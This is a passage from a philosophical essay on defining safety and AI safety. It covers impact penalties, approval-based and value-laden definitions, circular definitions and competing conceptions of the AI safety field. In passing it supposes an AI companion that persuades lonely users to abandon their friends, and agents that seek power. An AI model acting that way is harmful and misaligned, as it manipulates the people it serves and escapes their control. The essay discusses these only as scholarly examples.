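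where the baseline is the state of the world that serves as the comparison, and λ sets how much reward the system must give up to avoid a given amount of change.

The obvious way to measure distance is to count the things that differ from the baseline, but this treats an open door like a broken vase. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which counts the options that the system has destroyed:

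distance = (1/N) × Σ max{0, reach(baseline, y) − reach(actual, y)}

The sum runs over all N possible states y. In the simplest version, reach(s, y) is 1 if the system could get from state s to state y, and 0 otherwise. Opening a door destroys no options, because the system can close it again, but breaking a vase does, because the system can't restore it.

Soon afterwards, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation. Their method gives the system a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes each action according to how much it changes the system's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. It penalizes gains as well as losses, because they wanted to discourage systems from acquiring power.

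Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel. Taking the short route earns 10 points but breaks a vase. Taking the long route earns 8 points but leaves a door open. On the long route, a porter offers the robot a master key, which would make the trip quicker and worth 9 points. If the robot does nothing, the porter leaves with the key. The vase can be intact or broken, the door open or closed, and the key in the robot's possession or not, which makes eight possible states.

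From the baseline, the robot can reach the four states in which it has no key. After breaking the vase it can reach only two of those, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/8 = 0.25. For attainable utility, let the auxiliary goals be displaying the vase, shutting the door and entering a locked storeroom. Breaking the vase makes one of the three impossible and taking the key makes one possible, so each has an average change of 1/3. With λ at 9, the scores are as follows:

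| | Count of changes | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, vase broken | 10 − 9 = **1** | 10 − 2.25 = 7.75 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Long route, no key | 8 − 9 = −1 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 0 = **8** |
| Long route with key | 9 − 18 = −9 | 9 − 0 = **9** | 9 − 3 = 6 |

Each measure selects a different action, although the rewards, the baseline and λ are the same. Whether the robot should take the key presumably depends on what is in the storeroom, and none of the measures takes that into account.

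The choice of baseline matters just as much. Krakovna's group described a conveyor belt that carries a vase towards a drop, and a robot that earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the robot, the vase would break. If that outcome is the baseline, a penalty based on a simple count of changes applies for as long as the vase stays whole, so the robot has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

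Using the starting state as the baseline removes this incentive but creates another. If the belt is carrying somebody's lunch, eating it is a departure from the starting state, so the robot has an incentive to stop the person from eating.

A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The robot then leaves both the vase and the lunch alone. But if it has already started running a bath, doing nothing leads to a flood, so the baseline includes the flood and turning off the tap counts as a change.

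Low-impact methods also seem to forbid too much. A system that wiped out malaria would change the world enormously, and few people would call that unsafe. Supporters can reply that low impact is meant to be sufficient for safety, not necessary for it, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe some low-impact methods as "conservative" in that sense. But low impact isn't sufficient either. A heart monitor that stays silent while a patient's heart stops has changed nothing, because the patient would have died without it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that it would not be safe to switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use.

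Low-impact methods work best where doing nothing is harmless and most irreversible changes are bad, as for a cleaning robot in a house full of ornaments. Even there, somebody has to choose which features of the house to include in its description. If the description includes every speck of dust, vacuuming destroys many options. If all states have equal weight, killing a spider can be penalized as heavily as killing the family's cat. The designers can give the cat more weight, but then they are deciding which changes are harmful.

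### What informed people would approve

The farm manager case suggested a definition by approval, under which a use of a system is safe if and only if informed and reflective people would approve of it. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a similar definition of moral rightness, under which an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. In AI research, Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that a system should take whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could refer to how a group of wise people would judge an outcome.

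Hypothetical approval differs from actual acceptance, since people may accept a risk only because they don't know about it. Hypothetical approval also handles unforeseen dangers better than a list does. For example, an AI companion might gradually persuade lonely users to stop seeing their friends. Rules written in advance might not mention this, but people who knew all about it would probably object.

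Informed people can approve of something unsafe, such as a very risky drug for a dying patient. They can also disapprove of a perfectly safe program because it writes insulting poems. A defender could ask them to consider only safety and ignore hope, taste and cost, but they would then already need a notion of safety, as does a panel voting on how much risk is safe.

Defining safety by approval raises a problem from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If informed people would approve of a bridge because it is safe, then their approval is evidence of its safety. The definition would reliably pick out safe bridges but wouldn't explain what makes them safe.

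The approval of informed people does not seem to make the bridge safe. They would presumably base their approval on the load it can carry and how often similar bridges collapse. But then those facts seem to make the bridge safe, and the approval adds nothing. If they had no such reasons, their approval would be arbitrary, and a bridge that collapsed every week would count as safe as long as they liked it.

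One possible solution is to treat safety as response-dependent, a term the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. A concept is response-dependent if explaining it requires mentioning how certain people would respond in certain conditions. Colour is the usual example, since a thing is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light. On this view, the physical properties of a tomato's skin explain why it looks red, but those properties count as redness only because of how people see. Similarly, a low rate of collapse might explain why people would judge a bridge safe, while their concerns explain why collapses matter and how many are too many.

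The definition of red is circular, because "look red" contains the word "red". It would be useless to someone who had never seen colours, but it still implies that a tomato is red in a dark cupboard, that a colour-blind person can be wrong about its colour, and that a paint company can settle a dispute by asking people with normal sight to look at a sample in daylight. Some theories of colour deny parts of this, so the definition isn't empty.

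A response-dependent definition of safety might be that a use is safe if and only if informed and reflective people would judge it safe. This fails the substitution test because "safe" appears on both sides. But like the definition of red, it has consequences that someone could dispute. It implies that a majority can be wrong about safety if they lack information, that a dangerous product doesn't become safe because its maker hides the accidents, and that safety depends partly on what people care about. Engineers who think safety is just a low rate of injury would reject the last implication.

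The definition is informative only if its conditions are independent of safety. If red is defined by how things look in normal light, normal light can be described by its spectrum, without mentioning red. Similarly, "informed" could mean having seen the accident records and test results, and "reflective" could mean having heard the best objections and had a month to think. But if "informed" means knowing whatever it takes to judge safety correctly, a definition of the same form is true for any property. For example, a number is prime if and only if people who knew whatever it takes to recognise primes would judge it prime.

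We can avoid the circularity by defining safety in terms of a different response, one described without the word "safe". For example, a car might be defined as safe if informed and reflective parents would let their children ride in it. This definition is less accurate, though, because parents also refuse rides for reasons unrelated to safety and sometimes accept a dangerous ride to reach a hospital.

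Both versions also assume that the people would agree. People mostly agree about colours, but even well-informed people may disagree about whether a self-driving taxi is safe, and the definition can't be applied in that case until someone decides how many of them have to agree.

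## Whether value judgements can be removed from the concept of safety

Definitions of safety based on intention, specification, low impact or approval all require someone to judge which outcomes are bad. Möller argues that no definition can avoid this, because the concept of safety itself contains value judgements. If Möller is right, any accurate definition of "safe" will need at least one evaluative word in addition to physical facts and probabilities, and it may also be circular.

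### Thick concepts and body mass index

Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin concepts, because they evaluate a thing while describing almost nothing about it. Someone who hears only that Anna did the right thing cannot tell whether she repaid a debt or broke a promise. A thick concept, such as cruelty, describes and evaluates at once. If Anna was cruel, she did something bad, and it was bad in a way that has to do with hurting somebody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, such concepts have interested philosophers since the mid-twentieth century, partly because they bear on whether there is a robust distinction between facts and values.

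People can also attach approval or disapproval to a purely descriptive concept. Möller's example is body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Someone who weighs 80 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of about 26. Doctors usually regard a BMI above 25 as bad for health and one below 18.5 as too low. But a person who cared nothing about health would calculate the same number, because the evaluation comes afterwards. A muscular rower can accept the calculation and still reject the judgement that the result is unhealthy.

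Möller thinks safety is more like cruelty or courage than like BMI, because calling something safe involves a value judgement. On his view, engineers can't simply measure safety and leave others to decide how much of it they want.

### The argument in three premises

In *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), Möller argues that nobody can reduce risk to natural concepts such as probability and harm. (A natural concept is, roughly, one that scientists use to describe and explain the world, such as water or mass.) With some later work added, the argument runs as follows:

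1. To call something safe or risky is to evaluate it as well as to describe it.
2. People need value judgements to work out how large a risk is, and not only to decide whether to accept it.
3. If people need value judgements to tell what a concept applies to, no purely descriptive concept can do the same job.

It follows that "risk" and "safe" have no purely descriptive equivalent.

The claim that safety is evaluative is plausible, because a risk is normally a reason against doing something and a larger risk is a stronger reason. A film director's complaint that a stunt looks too safe is unusual because safety is normally a good thing. But these facts alone do not distinguish safety from BMI, which people also evaluate.

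The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about measuring risk. Nearly everyone agrees that deciding which risks are acceptable takes value judgements, which Möller calls external because they come after the measurement. Regulators often divide their work this way, with scientists assessing a risk and officials deciding what to do about it. Möller claims that the scientists' assessment also contains value judgements, which would be internal to the measurement.

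The severity of a harm is the simplest example of a value judgement within the concept of safety. Suppose a medical procedure kills one patient aged 25 and another aged 95. The two deaths are equally severe if we count lives. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life years instead, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. If the younger patient loses 50 such years and the older one loses 2, the younger patient's death is 25 times as severe by this count. No experiment could show which count is correct. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* (2018) similarly concludes that the standard notion of risk already implies that risk is value-laden. It also raises the question of whether risks to health and risks to the environment are comparable.

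Analysts must also make a value judgement about how much weight to give epistemic uncertainty. Similar judgements arise over who bears the harm and which harms count.

### The reactor and its maintenance staff

Suppose a new kind of nuclear power station were sealed so well that even a meltdown could not hurt the public. Its total expected harm would be lower than that of existing stations, but maintenance workers would have to go inside and face a far higher risk than such workers face today.

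To put invented numbers on Möller's case, suppose an existing station gives each of a million neighbours a 1 in 10 million chance of death every year, and each of 20 maintenance workers a 1 in a million chance. The expected number of deaths is about 0.1 a year. The new station removes the risk to the neighbours but gives each worker a 1 in 400 chance of death every year. This halves the expected number of deaths to 0.05 a year but makes each worker's risk 2,500 times as high.

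Möller thinks it is at least doubtful that the new station is safer. If the distribution of harm affects how safe a station is, then measuring safety requires a view about how harm ought to be shared, which supports the premise about measurement. The argument still works if the two stations are incommensurable, meaning that neither is safer than the other and they are not equally safe either.

A critic can answer that the new station is safer but unfair. Möller's treatment of other features of risk lends this answer some support. In surveys, people care whether they take a risk voluntarily, but Möller holds that this affects only whether the risk is acceptable, not how large it is. Möller also denies that control is part of the concept of safety, because control matters only through its effect on the chance of an accident. People might feel safer with a nuclear plant that depends on frequent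 decisions by its staff than with one that is almost fully automatic, but if the staff are slow or badly trained, the automatic plant is safer.

If voluntariness belongs with acceptability, distribution may belong there too. Both sides can agree that the new station is safer for the neighbours, more dangerous for the workers and less deadly in total, and disagree only about whether "safer" on its own refers to the total. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the concept of safety than it first appears. But anyone who wants a single ranking of the two stations still has to decide how to combine the workers' risk with the neighbours', and adding up the deaths is one such decision.

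Governments face the same choice with cable barriers beside roads. The cables save many people in cars but can be deadly for motorcyclists, for whom sliding off the road is often safer. In the early 2010s, Sweden was installing more of them while Norway had banned them, although the two countries usually take similar approaches to safety.

### Road deaths that are suicides

The other case concerns which harms to count. Suppose that for every 10 million journeys between two cities, 12 people die travelling by car and 9 die travelling by plane, so flying looks safer. But 5 of the car deaths are suicides, and none of the plane deaths are. If we exclude suicides, the figure for cars falls to 7, and driving looks safer.

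Möller thinks it would be wrong to count the suicides when a traveller asks which way of getting there is safer. These deaths are physically just like the others, so excluding them depends on a judgement about what the question of road safety is for. Möller calls this border normativity. It supports the same premise as the reactor case, because the judgement comes before anyone has calculated a risk.

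A defender of descriptive measures can reply that intention is a fact. An analyst could adopt the rule "leave out a death if and only if the person who died intended it". This rule would correctly count the deaths of passengers whose pilot crashed on purpose. Choosing the rule requires a value judgement, but investigators could then apply it without making any more.

This is a good reply for suicides, but it does not extend easily to every borderline case. A death caused by a meteorite hitting a car probably should not count against the road's safety, and an analyst could exclude meteorites by name. Most people would include deaths caused by ice, but they might hesitate over deaths from a bridge that collapsed in the worst earthquake for 500 years. "Leave out extraordinary events such as meteorites" seems like the right kind of rule, but an analyst has to decide which events are extraordinary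 in the relevant way, and that depends partly on what people may reasonably expect a road to withstand. A finite list of exclusions would be exact, but eventually something will happen on a road that nobody thought to list.

The case therefore supports Möller more strongly than the reactor example does. A traveller cannot deal with it by separating safety from fairness, because the dispute is about what to count, which comes before the question of fairness.

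### The open question argument

Möller also uses an argument that the philosopher G. E. Moore made about goodness in 1903. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But people who understand both words can still wonder whether some cruel pleasure is good. The question is open, so the two words do not have the same meaning. Moore thought the same argument applied to defining "good" as any other natural property.

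When expected harm replaces pleasure, the question becomes "This station has less expected harm, but is it less risky?" The reactor case shows that a competent speaker can ask this without being confused, so expected harm is not what people ordinarily mean by "risk", even if it is a useful quantity.

Philosophers have often objected that open questions prove little about what things are. Water is H₂O, but someone in 1700 who understood the word "water" could sensibly have asked whether it was, had anyone suggested it. According to the theory of direct reference, "water" refers to whatever stuff is in rivers and rain, and chemists discovered what that stuff is. David Brink and other philosophers suggested that moral words might refer to natural properties in a similar way. Risk analysts could likewise claim to have discovered that risk is expected harm.

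In *Direct Reference and the Open Question Argument* (2013), according to PhilArchive's summary, Möller replies that for people who believe in moral facts, Moore's argument still strongly supports the view that those facts are not natural. Risk at least differs clearly from water, whose nature chemists could settle by analysing samples. Examining more stations could not settle whether concentrating harm on a few workers makes a station riskier, since both sides already agree about everything an examination would reveal.

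A more serious limitation is that the argument applies to only one candidate at a time. It counts against expected harm, but not yet against a complicated measure that also penalises uncertainty and uneven distribution and excludes a long list of events. Möller doubts that such a measure would work when all these factors conflict. The failures so far are some evidence for that doubt, but they don't prove that every future candidate will fail.

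### Values that all science relies on

Defenders of a scientific notion of risk reply more broadly that scientists in every field rely on epistemic values, which are standards for good theories and evidence, such as reliability, testability and simplicity. If choosing between models of a reactor requires a judgement about simplicity, so does choosing between theories of gravity. Nobody concludes from this that mass is an evaluative concept, so these defenders argue that we shouldn't conclude that risk is one either.

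Möller accepts that epistemic values would be harmless but argues that risk analysts rely on other values too. Scientists usually try hard to avoid false positives, or claims to have found an effect that isn't there. Someone assessing a risk may have more reason to worry about missing a real effect. Suppose tests make it 90 per cent probable that a food dye damages the liver. A journal might refuse to call the damage established, while a regulator might treat the dye as harmful, because the harm each kind of mistake would do is different for each of them.

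The analyst could avoid taking sides by reporting "90 per cent" and letting others act on it. This works when the figure comes straight from good data. But when a complex system has failure records only for its parts, and none for the whole, the analyst must also decide which models to trust, and the consequences of error may affect that decision. Philosophers dispute how far this holds for science in general. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, survey the arguments against the "value-free ideal", the view that moral and political values should play no part in assessing evidence. If those arguments succeed, risk is less unusual than Möller suggests, but that gives little reason to think it can be measured without values.

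Epistemic values such as reliability and simplicity also cannot determine how severe a harm is, for example whether one death at 25 is as bad as 25 deaths at 95.

### Separating description from evaluation

The remaining premise is that a concept has no descriptive equivalent if applying it requires value judgements, and it comes from a debate about virtues. Bernard Williams and John McDowell argued that an outsider who made no attempt to understand why a community admired courage could not predict which new acts its members would call courageous. If "courageous" were just a description plus approval, the outsider could make these predictions by learning the description alone. Williams and McDowell concluded that the description and the evaluation in a thick concept cannot be separated.

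In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) accept the point about the outsider but reject the conclusion. They think Williams and McDowell considered only the simplest kind of analysis, in which the descriptive part alone determines what the word applies to. They propose two other patterns of analysis.

On one analysis, the descriptive part only limits what the term can apply to. A distribution is just if it is good and has some properties that concern how it shares things out and that make any distribution with them good. The definition does not specify these properties. Someone who calls rescuing a stranger "distributively just" has misused the term, because a rescue is not a distribution. But an egalitarian and a person who believes in rewarding merit can share the concept and both use the term correctly, while disagreeing about which pattern of sharing is good.

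In the other pattern, the description contains an evaluation. A courageous act is a good act in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous if Greek civilisation was worth dying for. Someone who dies rather than give a robber a nickel is foolhardy. To know which acts are courageous, one has to know which goals are good, but "good" is a thin word that does not itself mean anything like "courageous".

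Elstein and Hurka do not discuss safety, but the two patterns combine to fit it quite well. Roughly:

*x is safe if x is good in one respect, and there is some limit (not specified) on how likely x is to lead to bad outcomes and how bad they are, such that x is within the limit and being within it makes x good in that respect.*

The only evaluative terms in the definition are "good" and "bad". On this analysis, people who disagree about the reactor share a concept of safety but disagree about which limits make a station good. The definition contains no synonym of "safe", so it passes the substitution test.

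A definition of safety in terms of bad outcomes would fail if nobody could tell which outcomes are bad in the relevant way without first deciding what is unsafe. Elstein and Hurka consider the same worry about integrity, which they explain as sticking to a good goal. They answer that the goodness of a goal explains why sticking to it shows integrity, not the reverse. This answer is convincing for safety too. Burns are bad whether or not anyone is discussing safety, and a toaster that often burns people is unsafe because burns are bad.

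Elstein and Hurka agree with Möller that no pure description determines what is safe, but they disagree with him about whether the evaluative part of the concept can be separated from the rest. The disagreement matters more for defining safety. If the evaluative part can be separated, the definition of "safe" is evaluative but not circular, though it cannot be applied to any case until someone supplies the evaluations.

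Their reply also leaves some doubt about how much we can conclude from the outsider's failure. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why no description seems to capture everything an evaluative word applies to. For example, "tall" is not a value word, yet no single height separates tall things from the rest, since a tall toddler is shorter than a short adult. The difficulty of finding a description for "safe" is therefore weak evidence by itself that the concept depends on value judgements. The cases about severity and suicide are better evidence, because in them we can see which value judgement makes the difference.

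### Laying down a technical measure

An engineer might consider all this irrelevant, because a technical definition of "risk" or "safe" doesn't have to capture the word's ordinary meaning. A standards body can stipulate that risk means expected deaths per billion kilometres, which would make it as well defined as BMI. It can then measure the risk and leave the public to argue about how to use the number.

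Möller accepts that a clearly stipulated definition cannot be wrong, but worries that it changes the subject. When people ask which of two technologies is safer, they want an answer in their own sense of the word. An expert who answers in a technical sense without saying so has answered a different question. Möller compares this with the philosopher R. M. Hare's remark that someone studying how people use the word "good" is not free to redefine it.

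Replacing safety with a measurable quantity is harmless when everyone can see the substitution. An airline that publishes its deaths per billion kilometres misleads nobody, even if the figure omits injuries. Engineers who compare two versions of the same brake may need only a failure rate, because every plausible notion of safety would rank the brakes in the same order.

Differences between the technical and ordinary senses of "safe" matter when people act on the ordinary one. An old US Department of Defense definition made safety the protection of people and equipment "consistent with mission requirements". Under that definition, a vehicle that often killed its crew could count as safe if the mission required that risk, but a recruit told that the vehicle was safe would probably expect to survive a journey in it. Similarly, a parent who asks whether a chatbot is safe for a child could be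 misled if the company says yes because the model scored below a threshold on the company's own test.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, a stipulative definition should be conservative, which means that it should not allow anyone to establish new facts about the world. Defining "safe" as "scores below 5 on test T" makes it true that every model with a score of 4 is safe, but does not make such a model any less likely to hurt a child. Someone who reasons from the score to the word "safe", and from the word to a low chance of injury, makes the mistake of using a decision about vocabulary to establish a fact about children.

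The usual remedy is to give the measure its own name. People can then argue about whether a score below 5 is good enough for a child, just as they can argue about whether a BMI of 26 is unhealthy. If doctors had stipulated that "unhealthy" means "has a BMI above 25", the muscular rower would have had trouble stating the objection. A law or contract that requires a product to be "safe" cannot always use another word, and in those cases choosing a measure partly means choosing whom the law protects.

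### Value-laden, subjective and socially constructed

Many people infer that if safety depends on values, it is only a matter of opinion. Some social scientists have gone further. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1999 that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed". Möller thinks that such claims run together at least three ways in which something can depend on society:

- Money could not exist without a social practice. If people stopped treating banknotes as money, they would be only paper.
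- Some classifications change the people they describe. There were women before anyone had the concept of a woman, but being classified as one affects how a person behaves and how others treat her.
- Physicists needed centuries of shared ideas and institutions to form the concept of a quark. Quarks themselves did not need any physicists.

Every concept, including that of a quark, is social in the sense that people had to develop it, so this is no objection to the concept of risk. Like some classifications, a judgement of risk can also change how people behave. Drivers who hear that a junction is safe may take it faster and so make it more dangerous, but there is still a fact about how dangerous it then is.

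Even if risk were like money, it would still be real, since it is objectively true or false that someone sold a car for $2,000. Möller also points out that biased estimates do not make their subject unreal. Governments may exaggerate their oil reserves for political reasons, but the ground still holds a definite amount of oil. The danger of climbing K2 seems to be more than what people think of it, since climbers who think it is safe die there too.

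Evaluative concepts can also be objective in principle. McDowell and Jonathan Dancy both think that thick concepts can't be reduced to descriptions, but they also believe there are objective truths about morality. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later project by Möller on the philosophy of risk lists four conclusions. One is that the evaluative aspects of risk "do not threaten the objective dimensions of risk", and another is that risk analysis needs more deliberation.

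These arguments show that "value-laden" does not imply "subjective", but not that there is a correct answer about the reactor. Whether there is one depends on whether there are correct answers about how to share harm between workers and neighbours, a question for moral philosophy that Möller leaves open.

Whether or not value judgements can be removed from the concept of safety, assessments of safety can be objective in a more limited sense. Once a regulator has decided to count deaths equally, to exclude suicides and to cap each worker's risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, whether a station complies is a matter of fact, and both the regulator and the whole public can be wrong about it. People who disagree about values may ask different questions about the station, but its behaviour determines the answer to each.

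### Circles that matter and circles that don't

If safety is an evaluative concept, it may be definable only in terms of other evaluative concepts. For example, "safe" might be defined in terms of "acceptable", "acceptable" in terms of "harm", "harm" in terms of "bad", and "bad" in terms of one of the other three. Whether this circularity is a fault depends on what the definition is for.

A reductive definition explains a word in terms that someone could understand without already knowing that word. The traditional test is eliminability, which requires every sentence containing the defined word to have an equivalent sentence without it. An inspector needs a definition that passes this test in order to replace "this pump is safe" with claims about flow and failure rates and then check them.

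Other accounts map the connections between concepts without trying to replace any of them. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called this connective analysis. One connection is that if a pump is safe, then a pump that differs only in having a lower chance of every harm is also safe. Another is that a pump cannot become safer just because its maker adds a new way for it to injure people. A "safety score" that rises when injuries become more likely violates one of these connections, and a critic can show this without first defining "safe". But many different standards respect all the connections, so an inspector cannot use them alone to decide whether a particular pump passes.

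A description of how concepts relate can therefore be circular without being faulty, and may have to be if the concepts depend on each other. But circularity is a fault in a definition meant to settle cases for people who do not already agree about them.

Some definitions only look circular. Mathematicians define powers by two rules: m⁰ is 1, and mⁿ⁺¹ is mⁿ multiplied by m. The second rule defines one power in terms of another, but each step leads to a smaller exponent, so 2³ becomes 2² × 2, then 2¹ × 2 × 2, and finally 1 × 2 × 2 × 2. A software company could similarly call a program cleared if it has passed a test and every program it relies on is cleared. The word "cleared" appears on both sides of this definition, but if every chain of dependencies ends in a program that relies on no others, the rule determines whether each program is cleared.

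The rule fails when two programs rely on each other. Suppose both have passed the test. Each is then cleared if the other is, so the rule is consistent with clearing both and with clearing neither.

### Revising a guess

Logicians used to reject any definition whose circularity couldn't be removed. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed the revision theory, in which such definitions still have a meaning. An ordinary definition directly determines which things a word applies to. A circular definition can't do this, but it provides a rule for revising any guess about what the word applies to. In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta writes that the content of a circular definition is "given by a revision process". If repeated revision eventually gives the same verdict about a thing whatever the initial guess, that verdict stands.

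The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with an artificial definition that applies to Socrates, may or may not apply to Plato, and produces a contradiction for Aristotle. The same three patterns, and one more, can arise for safety when people's behaviour depends on what they believe is safe. Suppose a town adopts this definition:

*A walking route is safe if and only if few people get hurt on it when everyone knows whether it is safe.*

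The definition is circular because "safe" appears on both sides. To apply it, we guess which routes are safe, work out what would happen if everyone believed the guess, and use the results as the next guess.

| Route | If people believe it is safe | If people believe it is unsafe | After repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Few get hurt | Few get hurt | Safe |
| Motorway | Many get hurt | Many get hurt | Unsafe |
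| Underpass | Few get hurt, because crowds deter muggers | Many get hurt, because it is deserted | Depends on the first guess |
| Road crossing | Many get hurt, because drivers speed up | Few get hurt, because drivers slow down | Changes at every step |

If we first guess that all four routes are safe, the next guess is that only the footbridge and the underpass are safe. The third guess adds the crossing, because drivers now think it is unsafe and slow down. The fourth removes the crossing, and the guesses keep alternating in this way for ever. If we first guess that none of the routes is safe, the next guess is that only the footbridge and the crossing are safe, then the footbridge alone, then the footbridge and the crossing again.

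The definition classes the footbridge as safe and the motorway as unsafe whatever the first guess, so it settles both cases despite being circular. Gupta and Belnap call such verdicts categorical. The underpass and the crossing are pathological, because the definition gives no stable verdict on them that is independent of the first guess.

The theory shows that a circular definition of safety need not be empty, but it also identifies a practical problem. An AI system that drafts letters may behave like the crossing if staff stop checking its work once somebody certifies it as safe, and start again when the certificate lapses. No certificate that says only "safe" or "unsafe" could then stay correct. The town and the office can both avoid this problem by stating what happens when people behave in a particular way, for example "few people get hurt if drivers keep below 30 kilometres an hour"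 or "few wrong letters go out if staff read every one". These claims are not circular because they don't refer to anyone's beliefs about safety.

Revision theory can do little about the circular definitions of "safe" that usually worry people. The town's definition decides some cases because it relies partly on independent facts about how many people get hurt. Suppose instead that a safe system is one without unacceptable risk, and that an unacceptable risk is one that makes a system unsafe. Whether we start by guessing that a system is safe or unsafe, this definition returns our guess, however many times we apply it. Every system is then like the underpass. The theory also doesn't determine how many injuries count as "few". The town has to choose a number, and people who disagree about it will get different verdicts on the same routes.

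## Which harms the field of AI safety covers

A definition of AI safety as a research field can avoid the word "safe" by referring to harm, but somebody still has to decide which harms the field covers. That decision influences which projects a funder supports, which papers a conference accepts and which experts a government consults. Some researchers want the field to cover every harm from AI, including unfair loan decisions. Others want to keep a separate name for work on preventing human extinction.

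### Three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions of the field:

- On the Safety Conception, which they defend, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI.
- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.
- On the Engineering Conception, the field is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs to it if it applies that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

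The choice affects quite ordinary projects:

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a bank's loan software for racial bias | In | Out | In if it uses engineering methods |
| Testing a self-driving car's vision in fog | In | Out | In |
| Philosophical work on whether advanced AI would seek power | In | In | Out |
| Designing AI tools for new forms of political representation | Out | Out | Out |

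The last project is outside the field even on the Safety Conception, because it aims to provide a benefit rather than reduce harm. For the same reason, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from the field much research on who may legitimately hold power over AI.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a different boundary, limiting its scope to technical research on general-purpose AI. It therefore leaves out AI policy and self-driving cars, even though self-driving cars can be unsafe.

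Published papers suggest that researchers often understand safety more narrowly. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which covers topics such as discrimination and privacy. About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

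The definitions produce part of that gap. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, which put most work on social bias under ethics. They also did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. Their result about race depends less on the definitions. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only 3 had abstracts that described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of these 254 papers showed that filters for toxic language, which developers use to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. On the Safety Conception this is plainly safety research, but the researchers presented it as ethics.

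The two groups also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They sorted the papers by keywords, though, and 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields' lists, so many researchers are evidently interested in both subjects.

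### What the concept is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering to argue that researchers should adopt the Safety Conception. They don't claim that it describes how researchers behave. They judge each conception by how well it explains what the field's typical research programmes have in common and how well it helps to reduce the harms that AI causes.

For the purpose of explanation, they argue, the Catastrophic Conception leaves out too much. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that are not specific to catastrophe. A language model can give bomb-making instructions and produce hate speech because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception also leaves out central work, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

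Silva and Oduro's counts support the point about technical work, even though their definition of safety emphasised catastrophe. Of their 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were about interpreting how models work, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling models, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. But a researcher may study how models work to catch a deceptive superintelligence one day, and we can't tell that motive from a paper's topic.

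The Safety Conception also faces an objection that Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise against its rival. Under the rival, two papers could report similar experiments on present systems, but only the one whose authors mentioned future catastrophes would count as safety research. The Safety Conception also classifies projects by their aims, so it can treat identical experiments differently. If one company makes its image classifier more robust to prevent injuries and another does the same to win customers, only the first counts as doing AI safety research.

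To compare how well the three conceptions serve the purpose of reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of them. The community that adopts the Safety Conception chooses projects and experts purely by how much they can be expected to reduce harm. The other two automatically give less priority to some work, either because the harm it addresses is not catastrophic or because its method is not engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both would probably prevent less harm.

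Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the purpose of reducing harm, which is less biased than it may seem, because extinction is a harm too. Their argument may seem to assume its conclusion because, if a concept of AI safety should help to reduce harm, the best one will unsurprisingly be one on which AI safety means reducing harm. Someone who started from the purpose of keeping humanity alive could defend the Catastrophic Conception in the same way. But a person who thinks extinction matters more than everything else can also accept the purpose of reducing harm and put all the money into preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for this, although they suspect that work on catastrophes deserves no more priority than other work.

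The comparison between the communities is a weaker part of the argument. Choosing from a longer list can't give a worse result if the chooser always finds the best option, but real committees make mistakes, especially when they compare very different harms. Suppose a fund can support only one of two projects. The project on catastrophic harm would prevent 100 units of harm, and the project on everyday harm would prevent 60. A committee that compared them correctly would choose the first. A committee that chose no better than a coin toss would prevent 80 units on average, so a fund restricted to catastrophic harm would do better. If the two figures were reversed, the restricted fund would do worse than the coin toss. The Safety Conception is therefore the best choice for people who can compare unlike harms reasonably well, but we need evidence that people can do this.

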